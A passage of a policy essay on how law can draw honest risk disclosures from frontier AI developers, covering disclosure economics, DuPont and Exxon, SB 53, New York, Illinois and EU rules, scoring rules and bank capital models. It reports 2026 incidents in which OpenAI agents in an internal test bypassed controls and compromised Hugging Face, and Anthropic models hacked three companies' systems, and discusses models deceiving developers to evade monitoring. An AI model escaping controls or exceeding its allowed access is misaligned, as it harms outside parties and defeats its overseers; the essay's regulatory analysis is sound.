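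Outsiders also don't seem to punish companies much for staying silent. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. Across the whole group, the researchers think the scores mostly reflect how much each company chooses to care about transparency. Copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and competition discourages openness about computing power, but scores on most topics still ranged from near zero to near the maximum.

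A company could earn every point on risk by publishing alarming results, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, or even that its maker expects it to be. The scores cover models from the first half of 2025, before SB 53 and similar laws took effect.

### Whether buyers use what they are told

Unravelling depends on an audience that draws sensible conclusions from partial information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested this with 330 people and a simulated market of AI systems. ("Lemons" are products with hidden defects.)

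Each participant made 30 decisions: ten about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, ten about loan applications and ten about whether hotel reviews were fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer. The choice of system mattered because good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 percent of the time.

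The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for a third of the bad systems. A last group, who faced nine bad systems, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which revealed the bad ones.

With no information, people learned little from experience. They thought bad systems were commoner than they were when there were three, and rarer than they were when there were six or nine. The accuracy label didn't change how often people used AI, but it changed which systems they chose:

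| Bad systems out of ten | What participants saw | Extra coins per ten decisions, compared with names only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy label | 36 |
| 6 | Accuracy label | 24 |
| 9 | Accuracy label | 8 (could be chance) |
| 9 | Accuracy label and data rating | 91 |

Thirty-six coins is a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. The label lost its value in a bad market because most of the systems with a high mark were bad. When three systems were bad, seven of the eight with a high mark were good, but when nine were bad, only one of the four was. The sensible response was then to stop using AI altogether, and many people didn't. Full information helped far more, but people still handed over only 58 percent of their decisions, even though they could pick out a system that was right nine times in ten. They earned almost a fifth less than they would have by always using it.

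This is encouraging about partial disclosure, at least where most products are sound. It doesn't test unravelling, since the researchers put the labels on and no seller had a chance to hide one. The buyers also bore all the harm from their own mistakes. I would not expect people to attend as closely to a label about harm to strangers without some pressure from a regulator.

Erlei and colleagues review evidence on disclosure from older markets, and it is mixed. Before the law required nutrition labels from everyone, sellers of healthy food often volunteered them and sellers of unhealthy food often didn't. Hygiene grades on restaurant doors improved kitchens. But public report cards in healthcare also gave providers a reason to select patients who would make their results look better. A frontier developer with a published risk score could similarly choose tests its model was likely to pass.

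### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

If a law tries to end developers' silence by making them publish whatever dangers they find, a company can comply by finding none.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Suppose a test costs nothing, a developer doesn't yet know its score, and an official will accept any model whose expected risk is 3 or less. Without a duty to disclose, the official can't trust a developer that says it hasn't tested, because it could have tested secretly and hidden the result. The official therefore assumes the score is 5 and refuses the model. So the developer tests, and publishes the result if it is 1, 2 or 3, which gives it a 60 percent chance of approval.

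If there is a duty to disclose and everyone obeys it, silence means that the developer hasn't tested. The official then assumes the average, 3, and accepts the model. Testing would only add a 40 percent chance of refusal, so the developer doesn't test, and the rule meant to bring out information produces none.

The example is extreme because the test is free and the official is unusually unconcerned about untested models. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied a more realistic case in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), where information is costly to acquire. They find that for any given amount of testing, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use the results. But companies may test more when disclosure is voluntary, since they can keep bad results to themselves, which could make the voluntary rule better overall.

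In Dye's example, when half of developers have tested and disclosure is voluntary, a developer without a result looks like a 3.4. If it tests, it can publish a 1, 2 or 3 and hide anything worse, so it will look like a 2.6 on average. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.9 points. Under a duty to disclose, a developer looks like a 3 on average whether it tests or not, so it has no reason to pay for a test just to improve its image.

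That doesn't settle which rule is better. In the voluntary case, half of developers test and three-fifths of those publish, so outsiders see scores from 30 percent of developers, none worse than a 3. Under a duty to disclose, they would see more scores, including the alarming ones, as long as more than 30 percent of developers still tested. Many probably would, whether to fix the model, protect their own networks or avoid a disaster that would ruin them. Still, less testing would be a loss even if nobody published the results, because a developer that knows its model is dangerous can do something about it.

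Polinsky and Shavell find that if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, they don't care whether customers learn about the risk, and the two disclosure rules lead to the same result. If companies pay only when they have been negligent, the tension remains. The first result is less reassuring for frontier AI, because developers can't pay for the largest harms and optimistic developers don't expect to have to.

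Nobody seems to have measured whether disclosure duties have made AI developers test less, but there are signs that companies can miss problems they don't look for. Anthropic's late discovery that Claude had unintended internet access seems to have been an oversight rather than a strategy, but a company that wanted to avoid reportable findings could likewise delay discovery by not checking its logs.

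The natural reply is to require testing as well as reporting. An official who refuses every untested model in effect already requires testing, and staged approval makes it part of the rule. If all five developers must test and publish the results, outsiders learn all five scores, and no developer gains by avoiding the test.

A developer required to test can still choose how hard to look. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the developer reports a clean result. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, the official should lower her estimate to about 2 percent. If it catches only 30 percent, she should lower it only to about 15 percent. The two reports could look identical, so a rule has to cover the method as well as the result. The official needs to know how long the testers worked, what access they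 had and what dangerous behaviour they could have found. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

If developers have a duty to test, someone also has to decide which tests count, which is hard when the danger is new. A fixed list will omit some tests that matter. An open-ended duty to look for anything serious leaves the choice to the developer, whose existing beliefs about AI risk affect where it thinks it is worth looking.

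### What DuPont measured

The case of the chemical company DuPont shows what can happen when a law requires companies to report risks but only weakly requires them to test. DuPont used the compound PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment.

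In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, at least one of whom had passed it to her fetus. It later found the chemical in drinking water near the plant. The EPA got key documents only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained them while suing DuPont on behalf of a local farmer. In 2004 the agency accused the company of breaking its duty to report. DuPont settled the next year, without admitting liability, for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million of environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest of its kind it had ever obtained.

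DuPont withheld evidence. A blood measurement is equally useful to an official however worried the company that took it is, and the EPA could have used this one in 1981 without knowing anything about DuPont's beliefs. The EPA also couldn't infer anything from the company's silence, a real case of Dye's problem, because it had no reason to think that anyone had tested a pregnant worker's blood.

The wording of DuPont's reporting duty left room for the company's beliefs to affect what it reported. DuPont had to report only information that reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk, and it later said it had interpreted the requirement differently from the agency. Whether or not that explanation was true, the wording made it possible. A duty to report every finding of PFOA in a fetus, whatever the company thought it meant, would have left much less to argue about. SB 53's test of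 "materially increased catastrophic risk" for some AI incidents leaves similar room for developers' beliefs to affect what they report.

The Act also did little to make companies look for danger. Until Congress amended it in 2016, the EPA generally couldn't require tests without first showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it. DuPont did test its workers, but a company that hadn't would have had nothing to report.

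### What Exxon's scientists projected

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the projections that the oil company's scientists recorded or published between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the scoring method. On average, the scientists expected warming of about 0.2°C per decade, much the same as university and government scientists did. Over many of the same years, the company publicly emphasised that climate science was uncertain and its models unreliable.

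Exxon's climate science wasn't very secret, though people often cite it as a case of secret knowledge. The company's researchers published some of their work in academic journals, and outsiders with similar models were getting similar answers. The public didn't know that Exxon's own experts broadly agreed with the scientists whose work the company was questioning. A rule that covered only test results might have missed this, because the public mostly lacked the experts' judgement rather than the evidence.

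The internal documents record what the company's scientists projected, but even they don't quite show what the company believed. Its executives may have accepted the projections and hidden that they did, doubted their own staff, or avoided forming a view. A frontier developer could be divided in the same way between the people who run its safety tests and those who decide on release. A regulator that obtained every file would still have to guess which group's view the company's public statements reflected.

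Both histories are also easier to interpret in hindsight. We know about these companies because their documents came out and the alarming interpretation turned out to be right. Companies whose scientists raised false alarms don't attract this kind of study, so we can't use these two cases to estimate how often private worry is well founded. Supran and colleagues could grade the warming projections because temperatures are measured every year. A developer's private estimate that its next model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would be much harder to grade, even decades later with access to all its files.

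## What must developers report today, and does it reveal what they expect?

The law in the DuPont case required companies to report dangers but did little to make them look for any. Newer laws on frontier AI require large developers to plan how they will assess their models and to publish or report some of what they find. Four of these laws matter most. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act were in force at the end of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages from the same day.

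### Who reports, and to whom

The three American laws share most of their wording, because New York and Illinois followed California. At the end of November 2026, CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 53* (2025), still listed the text that the California Legislature passed in September 2025 as the latest version of SB 53.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revision replaced a computing-based threshold with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

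| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, 2027–2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
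| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 or 5 days for some kinds |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, including facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also include a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved, and review its framework at least once a year. It also sends the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts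 people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is slightly stricter. The state must agree to the schedule for internal-use summaries. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement every two years naming its main owners and a contact person, and the office can add reporting duties by regulation. Illinois requires a similar filing every year from 2027. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which lawmakers could still amend before it became law, requires frameworks from 2028 and requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits, as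 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

All three states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their laws set fines only for large frontier developers. A company with an extremely capable model and $400 million of revenue would break the law by hiding an incident, but none of the three acts would fine it. If the least worried developer determines the risk for everyone, this exemption from fines may cover a company that matters a great deal.

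The EU's AI Act requires any provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Systemic risk is, roughly, a danger specific to the most capable models. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a provider can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, which left it bound by the Act but not by the Code's more specific requests.

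The chairs of the Code's drafting groups assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the safety rules. They warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

### Evidence, judgement or intention

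| Duty | Where | When | What it brings out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a framework of thresholds and safeguards | All three states, EU Code | Yearly review | Intention |
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | EU Code | With the framework | Intention |
| Publish basic facts about a model | All three states | Each release | Evidence, but not of danger |
| Summarise risk assessments and their results | All three states | Each release | Evidence and judgement |
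| Send a model report to the AI Office | EU Code | Before release | Evidence and judgement |
| Summarise assessments of risk from internal use | All three states | Usually every three months | Mostly judgement |
| Report serious incidents | All four | Within days | Evidence |
| Forecast when a model will reach a higher risk tier | EU Code | With the framework | Judgement |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | Always | Nothing directly; limits what a developer may say |
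| File details of owners and contacts | New York, Illinois | Every two years; yearly | Evidence, but not of danger |
| Commission an independent audit | Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | Evidence of compliance |

The American laws mainly require developers to disclose what they intend to do, since a large developer must publish its framework and comply with it. They require less evidence than they seem to on a quick reading, because the developer has to give the public only a summary of its results.

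An accurate summary of a test result can lower an official's estimate of risk when the full result would have raised it. Suppose an official starts with a 20 percent estimate that a model is dangerous, and the developer reports only that the model scored below the company's threshold on a test. If 30 percent of dangerous models and 95 percent of safe ones score below the threshold, the official should lower her estimate to about 7 percent. But suppose the model scored just under the threshold, and dangerous models get such a score twice as often as safe ones. If she had seen the score, she should have raised her estimate from 20 to 33 percent.

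CalMatters' record shows that earlier versions of SB 53 required large developers to describe "in specific detail" how they tested for catastrophic risk, and to hire auditors starting in 2030. Lawmakers removed both requirements before the bill passed.

### Risk from models in internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send a state office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. These summaries give the office a chance to learn what a developer thinks about the danger from its unreleased models. That matters more as developers use their best models for months before release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

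The word "any" leaves much to the developer's discretion. SB 53 doesn't specify how deep an assessment must go or whether it must include a probability. A company must explain in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and it must follow that framework, so it can't skip the assessment. But a company that considers the danger remote can write a framework that calls for brief assessments and comply with it fully.

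As with Anthropic's published ratings, an official would learn most from how one company's summaries change over time. If a developer used the same scale each quarter and its rating rose, she could ask what prompted the increase. She might also notice if the rating stayed the same through a quarter with many incidents.

It is uncertain whether anyone in California reads the summaries this way. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical safety incidents, but doesn't require it to review the internal-use summaries. The act also explicitly allows the office to pass incident reports, but not the summaries, to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. New York's office may pass on both. The public won't see the incident reports or the summaries in any of the three states. An earlier version of California's bill would have made the internal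 assessments public, and the state Assembly's analysis lists their removal from public disclosure among the changes that narrowed the bill.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 comes closer than most laws to regulating what a company says it believes. It forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere statement can still break the law if it was unreasonable. New York and Illinois have the same ban and the same exception.

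A court could in principle use the reasonableness requirement to reject a wildly optimistic claim, but the requirement would be hard to apply when developers' claims differ because of their priors. In the testing example, Developers A and B reached 5 percent and 56 percent from the same result, without any error in reasoning. A judge who called one of those numbers unreasonable would be ruling on the developer's starting beliefs, and experts disagree about those.

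The ban should work better against a company whose public statements contradict its internal records. If a developer's own assessment put the chance of a disaster at 30 percent while its chief executive publicly said about 5 percent, an attorney general with both documents would have a plausible but not certain case. As with Exxon's climate projections, the executive might say that he had read his staff's estimate and sincerely disagreed.

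An objection that appears with *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, especially when their view is unpopular. The worry makes sense, because a statement in an interview brings a small legal risk that a company can avoid by saying nothing. But the effect seems limited so far. In September 2026, when the ban had been in force for eight months, Amodei warned about a takeover of the internet and Altman agreed that developers should pace the frontier. A large developer also can't stay completely silent, since it must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each major release.

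### What the AI Office can ask about the future

The European rules come closest to requiring developers to state their beliefs about risk. The Code requires signatories to estimate each systemic risk they identify, and the AI Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer sends the AI Office a model report with its analysis of these risks before release. A number with the reasoning behind it would give the office far more information than a word such as "low", because the office could try to work out how much of the number comes from test results and how much from the developer's prior.

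Signatories to the Code must also provide a forecast. Each signatory divides each main risk into tiers, which are levels of danger that it defines itself and links to safeguards. Its framework must then give "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. These estimates can be date ranges or probability distributions. The signatory must justify them, including its assumptions and uncertainties, and must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation.

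A developer's forecast of when it will reach a threshold makes its promise to act at that threshold easier to interpret, because the promise requires little if the developer thinks the threshold is decades away. Under the Code, the AI Office can see which companies expect to reach their thresholds soon and inspect those companies' safeguards first.

The office can also compare these forecasts with what happens. If two developers each gave a 20 percent chance of reaching their next tier within a year and both reached it, either their forecasts were too low or something unlikely happened. If the forecasts were sound and independent, both developers would reach their next tier only 4 percent of the time. The office can't check estimates of the probability of catastrophe this way.

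Even a good forecast of this kind reveals only part of what a developer expects. A developer may expect a dangerous capability to arrive very soon but trust its safeguards to prevent nearly all the harm. Companies also define their tiers differently, so their forecast dates refer to different events. And a developer has some control over when it reaches a tier, since it can slow a project down or decide that a borderline test result falls below the tier.

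Another provision lets signatories take account of surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates that they produce together with other providers. Pooling would probably make the forecasts more accurate, but if every company submitted the industry average, the AI Office could no longer tell which developers were more worried than others.

Someone also has to read the forecasts with this question in mind. In July 2025 the Code's chairs wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 staff. The AI Office has at least kept discussing the details with signatories. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, it considered at a July 2026 meeting how information about models' real-world behaviour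 could add to the evaluations that developers run before release.

### The rules applied to the incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, reported by CNA, the agents bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. This looks like the kind of warning a reporting law should bring to the state, but it isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report it.

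SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm to have already occurred: theft or alteration of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Someone could steal the weights of the world's most capable model without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was killed or injured. The Assembly analysis notes that lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that resulted in harm.

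That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but they could have done so without deceiving anyone. The deception must also take place outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so it probably couldn't rely on this exclusion if the agents had deceived it, though it might try to.

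Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the wording doesn't specify how to measure an increase. In the testing example, developer B's estimate rises by far more percentage points than A's, but A's nearly quintuples while B's nearly triples. Either developer could define "materially" so that the episode was reportable or so that it wasn't.

The same problem arises with the incidents at Anthropic, whose models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. If the cause was only a misconfiguration, as Anthropic first claimed, the models had carried on with a test on the wrong systems, and there was no deception to report. If the models had been hiding their actions from Anthropic, SB 53 might have applied.

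If New York's and Illinois's laws had been in force, they would have used the same four categories but shortened the deadline to 72 hours and changed when it starts. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. None of these deadlines helps if the developer hasn't looked for incidents, as Anthropic's late discovery of its models' internet access showed.

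The EU Code could have covered more. BCLP describes a duty to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. A developer would not first have to decide whether its model had been deceptive or whether catastrophe had become more likely. But it might still dispute whether a break-in at another company during an internal test was the kind of serious breach the Code covers.

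Outsiders can't easily find out when a company told the authorities about an incident, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information from January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. Illinois's is due in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Combined figures would show the public almost nothing about how developers differ. With so few large frontier developers, a total of three incidents could mean that three cautious companies reported one each, or that one reported everything and the others nothing.

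It would be even more useful to know what OpenAI and Anthropic had expected before these tests, but none of the incident rules in the state laws requires a developer to report how likely it had thought such an event was. In California, an incident report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The internal-use summaries for early 2026 might show what the companies expected, if they covered the risk of escape during tests. An official could then compare a company's summary with its incident report to see whether the incident had surprised it.

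### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The office would first have to learn of the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. That seems right for test results, though a missing framework or transparency report is easy to spot.

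The maximum fine is also small next to what a developer might gain by hiding something. Suppose that reporting a bad result would delay a release and cost $50 million in sales. A developer that hid the result would still be $49 million ahead, even if it was certain to be caught and fined the full $1 million. Fines for several violations would add up, and a scandal might cost more than the fine, but the fine itself is a weak incentive to report. According to the analysis for the California Assembly, the maximum was originally $10 million, which would still have left this developer $40 million ahead.

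Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with $20 billion of worldwide turnover could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission gained the power to impose such fines in August 2026 and made information requests that month. The power to request information may matter more than the fines, because it lets officials ask for the test score behind a summary.

### No general federal duty

CNA explains that the United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Other laws can apply if an incident causes a particular kind of harm. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal statutes add duties for industries such as healthcare and finance. Public companies must also disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors. An agent that exposed patients' records might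 therefore trigger several notices, but an alarming skill discovered in a laboratory might trigger none if nobody was harmed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which CNA says could include concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such an investigation can obtain internal documents that no disclosure law requires a company to publish. But proving deception depends on showing that what a company said differed from what it knew, so the FTC's power, like SB 53's ban, works much better against companies that hide evidence than against those that are sincerely optimistic.

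Several proposals would create a broader duty. One federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Such attempts are easier to recognise than a material increase in catastrophic risk, so reporting would depend less on what the developer already believes about risk. Senators are also considering a duty of care, under which the Secretary of Commerce could seek evidence that a company was taking precautions against harm.

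Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block dangerous releases. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that it would also require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight.

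A national law could also weaken the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, which would spare developers from reporting the same event repeatedly. But these provisions can't protect the state laws if Congress replaces them with something weaker.

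### Costs, and standards set too early

The obvious complaint about these requirements is their cost. A single incident could require reports to New York and Illinois within three days, to the AI Office within two or five days, and to California within 15 days. A large developer would also owe quarterly summaries to three states. Much of the cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.6 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.015 percent for one with $20 billion.

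For the three state laws, at least, reporting takes less work than one might expect from the number of reports. The laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in nearly identical words, so a developer could often use one document for all three. A developer can also meet SB 53's transparency duty with the system card it would probably publish anyway. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. It exempted smaller companies from the heavier duties to spare them the expense.

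The complaint about timing is harder to answer. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict catastrophe, and a law that prescribed today's tests might force companies to keep running them after better ones appeared. Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have copied one of its mistakes by adopting California's narrow definition of an incident almost word for word.

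SB 53 avoids part of this danger by letting each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, but officials then receive results they can't easily compare. The figures fixed in the law are more likely to become outdated. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may need fewer than 10^26 operations and fall outside the law. As computing gets cheaper, harmless models may exceed that threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office can add reporting requirements itself, though it can't rewrite the definitions in the statute. The EU Code requires "state-of-the-art" frameworks instead of fixed tests, and its chairs wanted a regular review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

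Waiting for better science would also deprive officials of the past results they need to find out which tests predicted trouble. A regulator that began collecting reports in 2030 would have no official record of what developers had expected before the incidents of 2026. This is a good reason to start collecting test scores, methods and dated forecasts early, but a much weaker one to start collecting summaries that each company writes in its own terms, since nobody will be able to compare those in 2030 either.

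## Can a regulator get honest risk estimates from firms that gain by shading them?

A developer that knows how a regulator will use its risk estimate has a reason to change the estimate. If a high estimate would delay a release, the developer gains by reporting a low one. Under the surcharge on optimists in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, it gains by sounding worried. The same company could therefore report a low risk to a safety office and a high risk to a tax office. To tell which way an estimate is biased, an official should first ask what the developer gains by reporting it.

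Elicitation means asking people what they believe in a way that makes it in their interest to answer honestly. Economists and statisticians have several methods for this, most of which involve money.

### Charging for bad forecasts

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is "proper" if forecasters expect their best grade from reporting what they really believe. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

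penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a developer privately believes there is a 20 percent chance of a serious incident within a year. If it reports 20 percent, its penalty is 0.64 if the incident happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If it reports 5 percent, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825. Lying raises its expected penalty by 0.0225, the square of the 15-point gap between its belief and its report.

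Now suppose the lower figure would also save the developer $10 million by sparing it a delay. To keep it honest, the regulator has to charge more than about $444 million per point of penalty (10 million divided by 0.0225). At exactly that rate, the developer would pay:

| Report | If the incident happens | If it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | $284 million | $18 million | $71 million |
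| 5% | $401 million | $1 million | $81 million |

The honest developer expects to pay about $17 million more than the liar four times in five. Honesty is worthwhile only because it saves money in the fifth case, which may not matter much to a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results. The penalties would also far exceed SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. A regulator could instead pay each developer a fixed amount minus the penalty. The fixed amount wouldn't change which report is best for the developer, but taxpayers might object to giving AI companies hundreds of millions of dollars for forecasts.

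Small lies are even harder to deter. If the rule delays any release with an estimate above 5 percent, a developer that believes 6 percent can avoid the delay by shaving off one percentage point, which raises its expected penalty by 0.0001 points. If avoiding the delay saves $10 million, the regulator would have to charge $100 billion per penalty point to prevent that. If the saving instead grows steadily with each percentage point shaved off, the developer will always understate its estimate somewhat. Suppose a developer believes 20 percent and saves $10 million by shaving off 15 percentage points, and proportionally less for fewer. At $444 million per penalty point, it does best by reporting 12.5 percent. At ten times that rate, it reports 19.25 percent.

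Shading is even harder to deter when the risk is a catastrophe, partly because the probabilities are small. A developer that believes 1 percent and reports 0.1 percent has understated the expected harm tenfold, yet under the Brier score this adds only 0.000081 to its expected penalty, so the rate would have to be about $123 billion per point. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes this lie much more heavily because its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its rate would have to be only about $711 million per point. But both rules rely on collecting the money after a catastrophe, when the developer may be bankrupt. In every year without one, a developer that understates its risk scores slightly better than an honest rival.

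A regulator would do better to score forecasts of events that happen often enough to show how accurate the forecasts are. Developers could forecast whether their next model will reach a given capability by a given date, what it will score on a test that outsiders run, or how often its agents will evade their controls next quarter. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to forecast when they will reach their next risk tier, and those forecasts have roughly the right form.

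Suppose a developer forecasts 20 unrelated events of this kind, believes each has a 20 percent chance, and reports 5 percent each time. If 5 percent were right, the chance of four or more events happening would be less than 2 percent, so an official could reasonably question the forecasts if that many did. If the developer's actual belief is right, the chance of four or more happening is 59 percent.

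Developers partly control these events, though, because a company can postpone a test or submit a weaker version of its model. Developers A and B from the earlier testing example could also predict every test result equally well and still disagree about whether a catastrophe would follow. Scoring forecasts would let a regulator see which companies understand their own models and report on them honestly, but the regulator would still have to judge whether a dangerous capability would lead to actual harm.

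### What banks did when their own estimates set their costs

Banking provides the best evidence on what firms do when their own risk estimates determine their costs. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Capital is expensive, so banks generally want to hold less of it than regulators would like. Older international rules sorted loans into broad categories and set a fixed capital requirement for each. The Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and required less capital when that estimate was lower.

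Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones, with about half of the loans, chose the new approach. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others. Two of these banks might lend to the same firm and both have to estimate its risk of default, but the estimate would affect capital at only one of them.

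Banks' estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when they counted towards capital requirements. The banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules showed no downward bias. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new approach, an increase of 76 percent. The banks also charged higher interest on these supposedly safer loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky.

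The underestimates could have arisen without anyone falsifying a number. Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is not about outright fraud, and they find no significant drop in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when that loan moved to the new approach. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. Once estimates affected capital, banks had a reason to lend where their models underestimated the risk, and little reason to add unfavourable information that the models lacked. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. It happened even though supervisors had examined and approved every model, and banks had to show that they had used the models internally for at least three years.

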